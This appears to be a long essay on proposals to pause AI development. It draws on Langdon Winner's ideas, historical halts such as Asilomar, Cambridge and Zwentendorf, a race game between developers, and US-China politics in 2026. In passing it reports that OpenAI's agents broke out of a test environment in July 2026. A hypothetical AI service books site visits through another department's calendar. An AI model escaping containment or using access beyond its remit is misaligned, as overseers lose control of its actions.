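The other approach treats technology as part of how people live. Winner had no name for its followers, a scattered group that included founders of free schools, members of communes and designers of small-scale technology. They worried about stress, having no voice in the arrangements that governed their daily lives, and institutions that frustrated the people they were supposed to serve. They also worried about jobs in which someone could contribute to a crime and honestly say he only worked there. People already have these problems, so a forecast of future damage would miss them.

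Winner concluded that realizing different ideas of social and political life requires different technologies. He imagined a perverse spirit that wanted citizens to feel powerless and leave everything to experts, and suggested that its best plan would be to keep the existing systems.

One way to sort the pause proposals is by whether their supporters would still have a reason to halt an AI that everyone knew to be safe. Supporters who are managing risks would let the work resume, while those who are choosing a way of life might still refuse, as a town might turn down a casino that was safe, solvent and honestly run.

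The draft treaty, Hendrycks's pause and Amodei's proposed law are meant to manage risks. Their supporters want to stop or slow AI because it may be dangerous, and they would lose most of their case if it were proved safe.

The signatories of the 2023 letter were concerned both with AI's risks and with whether some kinds of AI should be built at all. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only when confident that "their risks will be manageable" (quoted in Against Professional Philosophy's *Don't Pause Giant AI Experiments, Ban Them*, 2023). They also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber humans (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2023). That question goes beyond risk, because people might not want to create even a harmless mind. But the letter's practical demands, for safety rules and outside audits, deal only with the risks.

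The superintelligence statement of October 2025 goes further because it requires strong public support, as well as a scientific consensus on safety, before the prohibition is lifted. The public could therefore veto superintelligence even if scientists declared it safe, which is more power than Winner's panels would have had. But a veto comes at the end, and Winner wanted people to help decide what to build from the start. A poll showing that the public rejected superintelligence would not show what kind of AI, if any, people wanted instead.

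Senator Bernie Sanders gave a more democratic reason when he called for a moratorium on building data centres in December 2025. John Nichols reports in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance* that Sanders wanted to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up". That reason would still apply if AI were proven safe. His proposal also targets buildings, which help to entrench a technology once somebody has paid for them. But extra time would not give citizens more influence unless they also had a way to take part in decisions, such as a panel whose report officials had to answer.

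OpenAI's capability limits are hard to classify as either a safety pause or a remedy like Winner's. Altman and Brockman would restrict even a well-aligned system if people could no longer understand it, so the limits address people's standing in relation to machines as well as their safety. But developers could raise the limits by passing technical tests, without having to ask the public whether it wants to go further.

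Supporters of risk management have a good reply to Winner. If AI might kill everyone, preventing that comes before discussing the good life, because people have to be alive to choose how they live. Winner's approach has an advantage only if some people survive or if the danger was never that great.

### Winner on moratoria and innovation

Winner had considered this kind of argument long before the 2023 letter. In *On Technologies as Forms of Life and Other Matters* (2000), Brien asked him about Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who had suggested considering bans on some research in nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering. Winner agreed that these fields involved grave dangers and said that a moratorium on certain kinds of research "makes good sense". He thought another option was to test potentially disastrous projects in enclosed settings before any release. That option looks less reassuring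 since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

But Winner thought he might differ from Joy about the reason for halting research. Joy seemed to believe that only a threat to the species could justify it. Winner compared this with Thomas Hobbes's argument that people make moral commitments only when they face death. He believed that many other urgent problems should also make technologists change course, and he wanted them to follow their hopes more than their fears.

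About 22 years later, Górski and Jarosławski asked Winner in *We fertilize machines like bees to flowers* whether people should inhibit technological progress or limit innovation. He would not describe the necessary steps in those terms because he thought they got the order wrong. He said people should first ask what a good society is and what its main features are, and then discuss which technical changes would help bring it about.

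In the same interview, he showed little interest in the idea that machines might replace humanity. He expected some self-reproducing devices to appear in the coming decades. When the interviewers asked whether these would make people redundant, he answered that much of the world's population was already redundant and poor. He added that struggles over technical devices often matter less than basic political ones. His example was nineteenth-century New England factories, which depended on cotton picked by enslaved people, who are missing from the usual story of inventors and machines.

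The two interviews are easier to reconcile than they seem, because in 2000 Winner was asked about particular kinds of dangerous research, while the later question was about progress in general. He also distrusted the word "innovation", so he was unlikely to define his politics as wanting less of it. He told Brien that the word had replaced "progress" and meant moving ideas from the laboratory to the market as fast as possible, for the benefit of companies and wealthy consumers. In *The ideology of "innovation"* (2014), an interview he republished on his blog, he called himself an "innovation critic".

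By 2022, Winner had also become much ruder about Joy, calling him "stupid and illiterate" about the themes of his famous essay. He complained that Joy had featured the Unabomber's manifesto and seemed unaware of earlier and better critics, such as Mumford and Ellul. Winner did not take back what he had said about a moratorium.

A campaigner could fairly quote Winner in favour of stopping some research. But it would be misleading to present him as a supporter of pausing AI in general, particularly if the campaigner did not say what kind of society they wanted. Winner does not appear to have commented publicly on AI pauses since the 2023 letter, and we can only guess whether he would have signed it.

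### Winner's readers on AI

Scholars have applied Winner's work to AI, but hardly anyone seems to have connected epistemological Luddism with a moratorium. They mostly start from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. *Arrangements of Power* (Fox and Cressman, 2026) collects essays on his legacy, including the one by Williams. Another chapter, which the directory PhilPeople lists as *Artificial Intentions*, uses his idea of inherently political artefacts to discuss AI and government.

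Williams recommends that people build AI differently. He argues that neither AI nor its present form is inevitable, and gives the example of *watermarking*, which marks AI output so that others can identify it. Companies had called this infeasible, but it later emerged that OpenAI had a tool that could identify its own model's text with 99.9 percent accuracy, provided nobody had edited the text heavily. Williams uses the example to argue for redesign, but it also gives reason to doubt companies that call something impossible, and that doubt could extend to claims that nobody can pause AI.

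In the same book, *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) criticises philosophers for focusing on separate artefacts and their immediate social effects. A similar criticism applies to the pause debate when people discuss only what the next model might do.

Writers who recommend Luddism as a response to AI usually turn to the original Luddites. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* stresses the Luddites' concern over who controlled technological change. Charles Logan, one of Shah's co-authors, and two colleagues also wrote about the Luddites in Kappan, a magazine for educators. Logan and his colleagues complain that teachers are having to adapt their work to the latest tool, when their teaching goals should determine which tools they use. The problem they describe is very close to Winner's reverse adaptation.

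The philosopher Robert Hanna (2026), in *Why Read Digital Technology for Humans*, comes closest to Winner's wording. He advocates a *neo-Luddism* in which people refuse, non-violently dismantle or radically transform any digital technology that harms and oppresses ordinary people. But Hanna would dismantle a technology after judging it harmful, while Winner wanted to disconnect it to help judge it.

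### Suspending an AI service in one office

A government considering a training pause could still learn from Winner's method. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* calls the choice between AI and no AI a false dilemma, and recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. One such experiment would be to remove an AI service temporarily.

Suppose a large city's building-permit office has used an AI service for two years to summarise applications, list missing documents and draft decision letters. The office has twelve teams, each deciding about 100 applications a week. The city announces a fixed four-week trial of disconnecting teams from the service, and a panel of residents helps choose what staff should record. Fire and structural checks continue unchanged, because a mistake there could kill someone. Managers will reconnect any team whose backlog passes an agreed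 limit.

The city then draws lots. Four teams keep the current service, four lose it, and four go back to last year's version, if the supplier still runs it. Winner did not suggest using an older version, but that group is the most relevant to a training pause, which would let users keep what they have and only delay something better. Comparing the teams on last year's version with those on this year's gives a rough idea of what users would miss by waiting a year.

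The results might look like this.

| Service | Average decisions per team per week |
|---|---|
| Current version | 100 |
| Last year's version | 97 |
| None | 80 |

On these invented figures, losing the service means 20 fewer decisions a week, but being a year behind means only three fewer. A minister who used the larger figure as the loss from a one-year training pause would overstate that loss by a factor of almost seven.

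However, a trial in one office could not establish the smaller difference. Four teams working for four weeks produce 16 weekly totals for each version. If those totals typically vary by about ten either way, the difference between the two averages has a *standard error* of about 3.5, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it. A fall of three could therefore easily be luck, though a fall of 20 would be unmistakable. For three to be twice the standard error, the government would need about 90 weekly totals for each version, or the same trial in six offices.

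The staff's notes could include details that don't appear in the totals. Some officers may find that they can no longer judge an application without a summary. Others may discover that the service had been booking site visits through another department's calendar, or that applications have become longer since architects began writing them with AI. Auditors should also check a sample of decisions from every team, because the teams without AI might be slower but more accurate.

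The trial would show whether the office could manage if a regulator suddenly had to withdraw a model. This matters for any law that lets officials block a dangerous system already in use. Repeating the trial every year would show whether dependence was growing. If the loss without AI rose from 20 decisions to 35 and then 50, the office would be approaching the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is hard to control because people rely on it. The office could respond by having staff regularly practise the old procedure.

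The government could not learn from the trial whether the next model would be dangerous, whether researchers would use a pause well, or whether other countries would observe it. The trial would also be weak evidence of how much harm a delay would do in other fields, since a year's progress might make little difference to building permits and a great deal to medical research. And the next version might do something that comparing older versions would not predict, such as deciding applications without an officer. The residents' panel could use a month of the staff's notes to discuss whether the city would want that before anyone offered to sell it.

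## Earlier halts of other technologies

The city's trial is imaginary, but scientists, councils and voters have halted real technologies. Four well-documented cases, all in biology or nuclear power, include halts that lasted seven months and one that has lasted almost fifty years. These cases show that people can stop work that has money and talent behind it, but it is much harder to establish how often they do.

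### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces alarm about the technique to 1971, when Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His team then planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step.

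By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made joining DNA much easier. Researchers who heard about it at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead it. He and six other scientists met for one day in April 1974. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

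In July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently and might spread. Researchers would wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to contain them. The scientists acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold back worthwhile experiments.

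Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that researchers universally observed the moratorium, although many disliked it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also describes it as universally observed, and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The letter that called for the moratorium provided for no inspections, so a small breach could have gone unnoticed. But its signatories were unusually well placed to persuade their colleagues, because they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and were asking others to join them in holding back. The 2023 open letter on AI, by contrast, was addressed to laboratories whose leaders had mostly not signed it.

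The moratorium's supporters also arranged an invitation-only meeting to decide what should happen next. It took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media.

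Some scientists arrived at the meeting impatient. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Others became more cautious as the meeting went on. The working group on animal viruses first reported that existing precautions were enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented, insisting that researchers wait until they had both suitable laboratories and DNA carriers that were safe in theory. A day later the group unanimously endorsed both kinds of protection.

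On the last morning, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on a statement that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". According to Fredrickson, support was overwhelming. Only four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement, but they included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter that started the halt. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing its wording.

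*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching safeguards to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks and showers. It still asked researchers to defer work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, work with toxin genes, and large cultures that could make harmful products. The day after the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and strict controls followed for nearly four years, until the rules were substantially relaxed at the end of 1978.

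The participants learned more about safeguards than about the danger. They found that biologists could breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which, according to the summary statement, could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. But they could not find out whether recombinant DNA was dangerous because, as Fredrickson observes, answering that question would eventually require the forbidden experiments. A 1977 conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* would become an epidemic pathogen. By 2004, Berg could cite hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

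The halt looks unnecessary in hindsight, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1974, and rules that most of the field accepted were well worth a seven-month delay.

The public had almost no part in the conference. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an organisation of politically active scientists, which wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg later defended the narrow agenda. He said the scientists had agreed quickly because they had raised the problem themselves, before a settled opposition had formed. He doubted that the same format could resolve disputes in which people had money at stake or irreconcilable moral views.

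### A residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the debate reached the Cambridge City Council, which held two crowded hearings about Harvard University's plan for a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople and did not understand it.

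At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It covered experiments that needed safety level P3 or P4, which the new NIH guidelines reserved for the more dangerous work. Less hazardous experiments could continue. The council also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

The city manager chose its members. Some people advised him to mix supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens. In a letter to the council that August, the City of Cambridge (1976) explained that he decided against this because he expected it to create antagonism. He appointed residents instead and asked them whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health.

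Cambridge Day describes a group that included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research, but some members knew something about the subject, since the City of Cambridge letter lists a doctor certified in infectious diseases and a public health nurse. The group met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing both sides.

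The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that the board took longer than the council had allowed, and the council extended the moratorium by another three months. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under safety rules adapted from the NIH guidelines. Vellucci asked for another 90 days, but Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the council gave him 30.

Vellucci then proposed a complete ban, which failed. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* records that he voted for the ordinance anyway, making the decision unanimous. The ordinance included the eight amendments the board had recommended. The halt had lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the scientists' own moratorium.

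The council had split 5–4 over stopping the research, but it agreed unanimously on the terms for resuming it. The board probably deserves much of the credit, because it gave councillors on both sides a recommendation from neighbours who had nothing to gain. Its members had questioned experts much as the panel at a Danish consensus conference does, but they did so while the research was stopped and the council was waiting for their answer. The halt also gave Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a strong reason to explain themselves patiently.

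Campaigners for a pause might find the result less encouraging, since the residents listened for four months and then recommended that the research resume. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had both the existing data and the more polished argument. Polish should not decide such a question, and a wealthy university can usually pay for more of it than its critics can. But the board attached conditions that the city then wrote into law, so it did not simply accept the universities' case.

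### The reactor at Zwentendorf

Austria began building its first nuclear power station in 1971 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres from Vienna. By June 1978 the plant was finished and had every permit it needed. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky then called a referendum on whether to start it.

In a television advertisement quoted in the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, the plant's operating company promised an uninterrupted power supply and protection from extortion by oil suppliers. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, recalls that the supporters' strongest argument was that the country could not waste so much money.

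Austrians rejected a law allowing the peaceful use of nuclear power in a referendum on 5 November 1978. According to *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, 49.53 percent voted in favour, on a turnout of 64 percent. The 1,576,709 votes in favour imply a margin of about 30,000, so Austria would have had a nuclear power station if 15,000 of the people who voted no had voted yes.

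Austria's parliament passed a law prohibiting nuclear energy in December 1978, but the owners of the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant kept it for more than six years while politicians went on arguing about it. According to the plant's *After the Referendum*, the shareholders agreed on a "secret liquidation" in March 1985 and began selling the fuel rods and other parts. Employees found work elsewhere in the energy industry. The project had cost 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, few Austrians wanted to reopen the debate over nuclear energy.

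A referendum lets citizens make a decision without requiring them to study it. PLAGE remembers the campaign as a democratic awakening, but it was on the winning side, which may have influenced its account. Some voters surely thought hard about reactors, while others may have been voting mainly for or against the government.

The case bears on Winner's claim that equipment, investment and habit fix a choice once people have introduced a technology. Austria had the equipment and had made the investment, but nobody had yet used electricity from the plant. Austria might have found it much harder to switch off a reactor that was already heating people's homes than to write off a billion euros' worth of unused machinery. If so, habit matters more than money, and a halt is still possible after the money has been spent, as long as people don't yet depend on the technology.

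### Experiments on dangerous viruses

*Gain-of-function* research changes an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. In the controversial experiments, scientists make viruses more transmissible or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might start, but the altered virus could start one if it escaped.

In 2011 an American advisory board tried to keep details of two studies from publication because the research teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers, including the heads of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this work to give governments and the public time to discuss it. The researchers ended the pause after about a year, although some had to wait longer for their governments' permission to resume.

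On 17 October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause was to last until a broad deliberation had produced a new policy. A funding pause is easy to enforce because the government can withhold the money, but it doesn't forbid anyone to do the work with other money or in another country.

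The deliberation took more than two years. An expert advisory board and the National Academies each held meetings that brought in broad public discussion, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies* from ASPR, the part of the US health department that handles emergencies. In early 2017 the White House told departments that they could lift the pause once they had adopted a suitable review procedure. The health department adopted one in December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the halt on the 19th, after three years and two months.

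The new procedure covered very little research. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four reviewed projects. Two had received funding in 2013 but then fell under the pause, so the researchers had to spend the money on other work in the meantime. When the government lifted the pause, CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* cited experts who welcomed the decision but thought important questions remained, such as how to publish the results responsibly, which had started the argument in 2011.

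So the pause led to a procedure but did not settle how dangerous the research was or what to do with its findings. The dispute resumed, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Who deliberated, and what nobody switched off

| Halt | What stopped | Who decided | Length | What ended it | Part played by lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
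| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists in the field | Seven months | Agreed safety rules | Almost none |
| Cambridge, 1976 | The riskier experiments, in one city | City council | About seven months | A local law with safety conditions | A residents' board heard evidence and advised |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Start-up of a finished reactor | Voters, then parliament | Still in force | Nothing so far | A national vote |
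| Bird flu, 2012 | Experiments on how H5N1 spreads | Scientists in the field | About a year | The scientists' own announcement | No formal part |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Federal funding for some virus experiments | US government | Three years and two months | A review procedure | Discussion at experts' meetings |

Only Cambridge combined a halt with organised deliberation by ordinary residents, so it is the closest precedent for pairing a pause with the kind of panel Winner recommended to Congress in 2003. One city's handling of one question is limited evidence that the method would work elsewhere, but the board finished its work within months, on a subject most of its members had never studied.

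All of these halts resemble a pause in AI training much more than they resemble Winner's method, because nobody disconnected a system already in use in order to learn from its absence. Austrians had never drawn power from Zwentendorf. The biologists stopped experiments, most of which they had barely begun, and the people affected were mainly other biologists. The virus projects that lost their funding in 2014 came closest, since work already under way had to change, but the government was trying to prevent an accident, not to study what researchers would do without the experiments.

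### Two collections of cases

A few famous examples can't show whether halts are rare, so two groups of researchers have looked for more.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes only cases in which someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. This rules out a company that drops a product because it would lose money. It might also rule out part of the 1974 moratorium, since the biologists who stopped were among those a laboratory accident would have hurt.

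AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, lists three cases that the group had investigated.

- *Geoengineering*, which would cool the planet deliberately. The group estimates its value at one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century, and says that opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments that would have to come first.
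- *Nuclear power*, which some countries gave up at a cost of perhaps one to ten billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings.
- *Vaccine challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The group puts the cost of not using them against COVID-19 at 100,000 to a million lives, as well as trillions of dollars, and attributes the restraint to the ethics boards that must approve medical research.

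These estimates span a factor of ten, and each depends on a guess about how the technology would have turned out. If the figure for vaccine trials is even roughly right, the restraint was a disaster. A long list of halts would therefore show that societies can halt technologies, but not that they choose the right ones.

The list adds eleven plausible cases that the group had not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Three others did not meet the criterion, including the periods when funding for AI research fell sharply. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes the project more loosely, as covering people who chose not to develop a technology or who showed hesitation or caution. Somebody has hesitated over nearly every important invention, so under that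 description the list could become very long.

Matthijs Maas, who has worked on AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, has a broader list of about 160 candidates for technologies that people delayed, held back from or abandoned after developing them. He warns that many need much more analysis. In his essay in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people left a surprising number of promising technologies unbuilt, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. For instance, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller had in mind.

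Not all of Maas's candidates involve restraint in the ordinary sense. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, but nobody had thought of it, so they can hardly have been resisting it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also includes the electric car, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly, he suggests, because buyers found petrol engines more masculine. Early batteries were also heavy and soon ran flat, and a driver who chose petrol for that reason was not showing restraint.

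### How the collectors chose their cases

AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. This is a reasonable start, but it favors cases that the researchers and the people they asked already remembered. People looking for halts will also find more of them than people looking for failed attempts to halt something.

Maas argues that the bias runs the other way, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but mostly forget the machines that were never built. Those who do hear of one tend to assume that it would never have worked. He is probably right that many such cases have been forgotten, but so have many petitions and campaigns that achieved nothing, and nobody has collected those.

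The collections also miss most short halts, because AI Impacts looks for technologies that people did not pursue. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA research after seven months, so it doesn't appear on the list, and neither does gain-of-function research. But the 2023 letter proposed a short halt. If short halts are common, a list of abandoned technologies will badly understate how often people halt work on a technology.

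AI Impacts counts nuclear power as one case, although Austria, Italy and Germany each decided separately. Maas's abandoned weapons programmes could likewise count as one case of restraint or more than twenty. The totals of three and 160 therefore differ partly because the two projects count different things, and it would be a mistake to average them or treat the larger as an update of the smaller.

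### What the lasting halts had in common

Only Austria's halt has lasted, so finding a pattern also requires the cases AI Impacts investigated. The clearest difference is who made the decision. The 1974 and 2012 moratoria were run by scientists who wanted to get back to work and looked for conditions under which they could. Voters decided about Zwentendorf, and an ethics board decides about a challenge trial, and neither group's careers depended on approval.

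The lasting halts also took less effort to maintain. Zwentendorf could not start without a law allowing it, and a vaccine trial can't start without approval, so these halts stayed in place unless someone acted to end them. In Cambridge, the moratorium would have expired after three months if the council had not voted again. The 2014 funding pause came with a promise to end it once there was a policy, which officials then began writing. Supporters of an indefinite AI pause would presumably want an arrangement like Austria's, where developers would need permission before training a model.

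People could also manage without the technologies they gave up for good. Austria had other sources of electricity, and vaccine makers had slower kinds of trial. A biologist in 1974 who wanted to copy an animal gene in bacteria had no comparable substitute. Germany's case is different because it decided in 2011 to close reactors that were already running, but it closed them over a dozen years, while other power stations supplied the electricity. This gradual, permanent closure was meant to remove a risk, whereas Winner proposed a month of trial and reflection.

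These shared features may have contributed to the halts without being sufficient. If 15,000 Austrians had voted differently, Zwentendorf would have opened despite having all of them. To learn whether the features matter, a researcher would have to find proposed halts that had them and failed, and neither collection includes any. Geoengineering also fits the pattern only loosely, because its opponents have discouraged early experiments but no single authority has refused permission.

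### Why nobody can give a rate

The historical cases refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a promising technology. They don't show whether halts are rare, because nobody knows even roughly how many technologies have faced serious calls for restraint. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates proved genuine, people would have heeded half of those calls with a total of 320 technologies, but one percent with a total of 16,000.

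The four cases can't supply the missing total, because they are well known for being halts. They also aren't fully independent. The Cambridge moratorium concerned the same technique as the Asilomar conference, and the city's board worked from guidelines that grew out of the conference. All of the biological halts stopped work in laboratories that depended heavily on public money, which gave funders' rules great weight. A funding agency has less influence over a company that pays for its own training runs.

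A better study would start with proposals, regardless of how they turned out. Over a fifty-year period, a researcher could collect every call for a moratorium in a few leading scientific journals, or every bill for one in several legislatures, and record whether anything stopped, for how long, and whether the work resumed on different terms. The list would still miss technologies that people dropped quietly, but it would include failed proposals such as Vellucci's complete ban and the 2023 letter on AI.

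## Why halts are seldom adopted

Nobody knows how often societies refuse to halt a technology, but for AI the refusals are recent and well documented. No leading laboratory stopped when the 2023 letter asked it to, and by early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had ordered its developers to stop training frontier models. Supporters of a pause usually blame competition. Some blame the industry's money, or the difficulty of giving up something people already use. The people in charge may also simply have thought it better to continue. Each explanation implies something different about who will agree to stop, and the events of 2026 help us choose between them.

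### A game with two developers

Competition can prevent a halt that every competitor wants. Suppose two developers must each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they take more risks and neither gains a lead. A developer that pauses while the other races falls behind and gets 0. The result depends on what a developer gets by racing while the other pauses.

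| Choice | Payoff if the other pauses | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when a lone racer gets 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when a lone racer gets 2 | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other developer pauses. A developer that pauses gets 3 if the other also pauses and nothing if the other races, so it averages 3*p*. If a lone racer gets 4 and two racers get 1 each, a developer that races averages 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is 1 more than pausing, whatever *p* is, so both developers race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

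When a lone racer gets only 2, the expected value of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better if 3*p* is more than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be more than one half. This game is called a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a deer together but may each leave to chase a hare. A developer might see AI this way if it expected that taking the lead recklessly would end in a disaster that harmed the leader too.

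To secure a pause in the stag hunt, an inspector only has to convince each developer that the other will probably pause. That assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer who is certain the other has paused still gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. Inspection helps there only if the other developer can respond to what it finds.

Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the honest developer to resume, so that both receive a payoff of 1. Cheating on a partner who pauses then yields 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 3 when *d* exceeds one third. The honest developer also does better, getting 1 instead of 0 whenever inspectors catch the cheat. Pausing becomes the better choice when *p*, the probability that the other developer pauses, exceeds (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). If inspectors catch half of all cheats, each developer must think the other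 more than 50 percent likely to pause. If they catch 90 percent, the threshold falls to about 6 percent.

Agreement is harder with more developers. Suppose eight developers are playing the stag hunt and a single racer spoils the pause for everyone else. If a developer is 90 percent sure that each of the other seven will pause, and their choices are independent, it can be only 48 percent sure that all seven will, so it should race.

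In June 2026, Anthropic described the problem in a way that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. According to Channels TV, the company thought developers would be enormously tempted to keep working quietly during a pause. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. This is a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster, but it does show a company taking a dangerous risk to keep up with a rival.

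The companies' own pauses in 2026 fit the game less well, since pausing alone for a few weeks evidently harmed a company much less than the 0 in the table suggests. Competition better explains the absence of long halts. But it leaves out governments, which could order every developer in a country to stop on the same day so that no company had to stop alone, although governments have rivals too.

### Washington and Beijing

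President Donald Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race with one winner. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that on 13 September he played down calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins." Two weeks later, after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his claim that America led China by at least a year and that China therefore wanted to stop American progress. He repeated the slogan about winning on 20 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

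China has not offered to stop either. When a reporter asked about Amodei's September essay, which had also called for chip controls against China, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that China's minister of state security called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers and linked American talk of security to the chip restrictions. But Castillo and Chan note that he wanted China to speed up building a system for managing AI's security risks.

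Each government has some reason to be suspicious of a proposed halt, because its design affects who benefits. If everyone stopped training on the same day, the United States would keep its lead. A ceiling on capability would let Chinese companies catch up, because American companies would reach it first and have to wait. Continued chip controls would make either version worse for China.

The two governments have agreed to smaller measures. In September they promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined an agenda that included evaluating advanced models before release and preserving human control, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed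 that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

None of this slows development. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had begun requiring licences for advanced chips sent to any data centre worldwide that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

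Rivalry with China gives American officials a reason to refuse a unilateral pause. They might still refuse if China agreed to stop too, because Trump has other reasons for wanting to continue.

### The benefits of continuing

In September Trump told Americans not to "kill the golden goose" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*). He has called warnings about AI a hoax and regards data centre construction as a boon to the American economy. Most economists agree, with caveats, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

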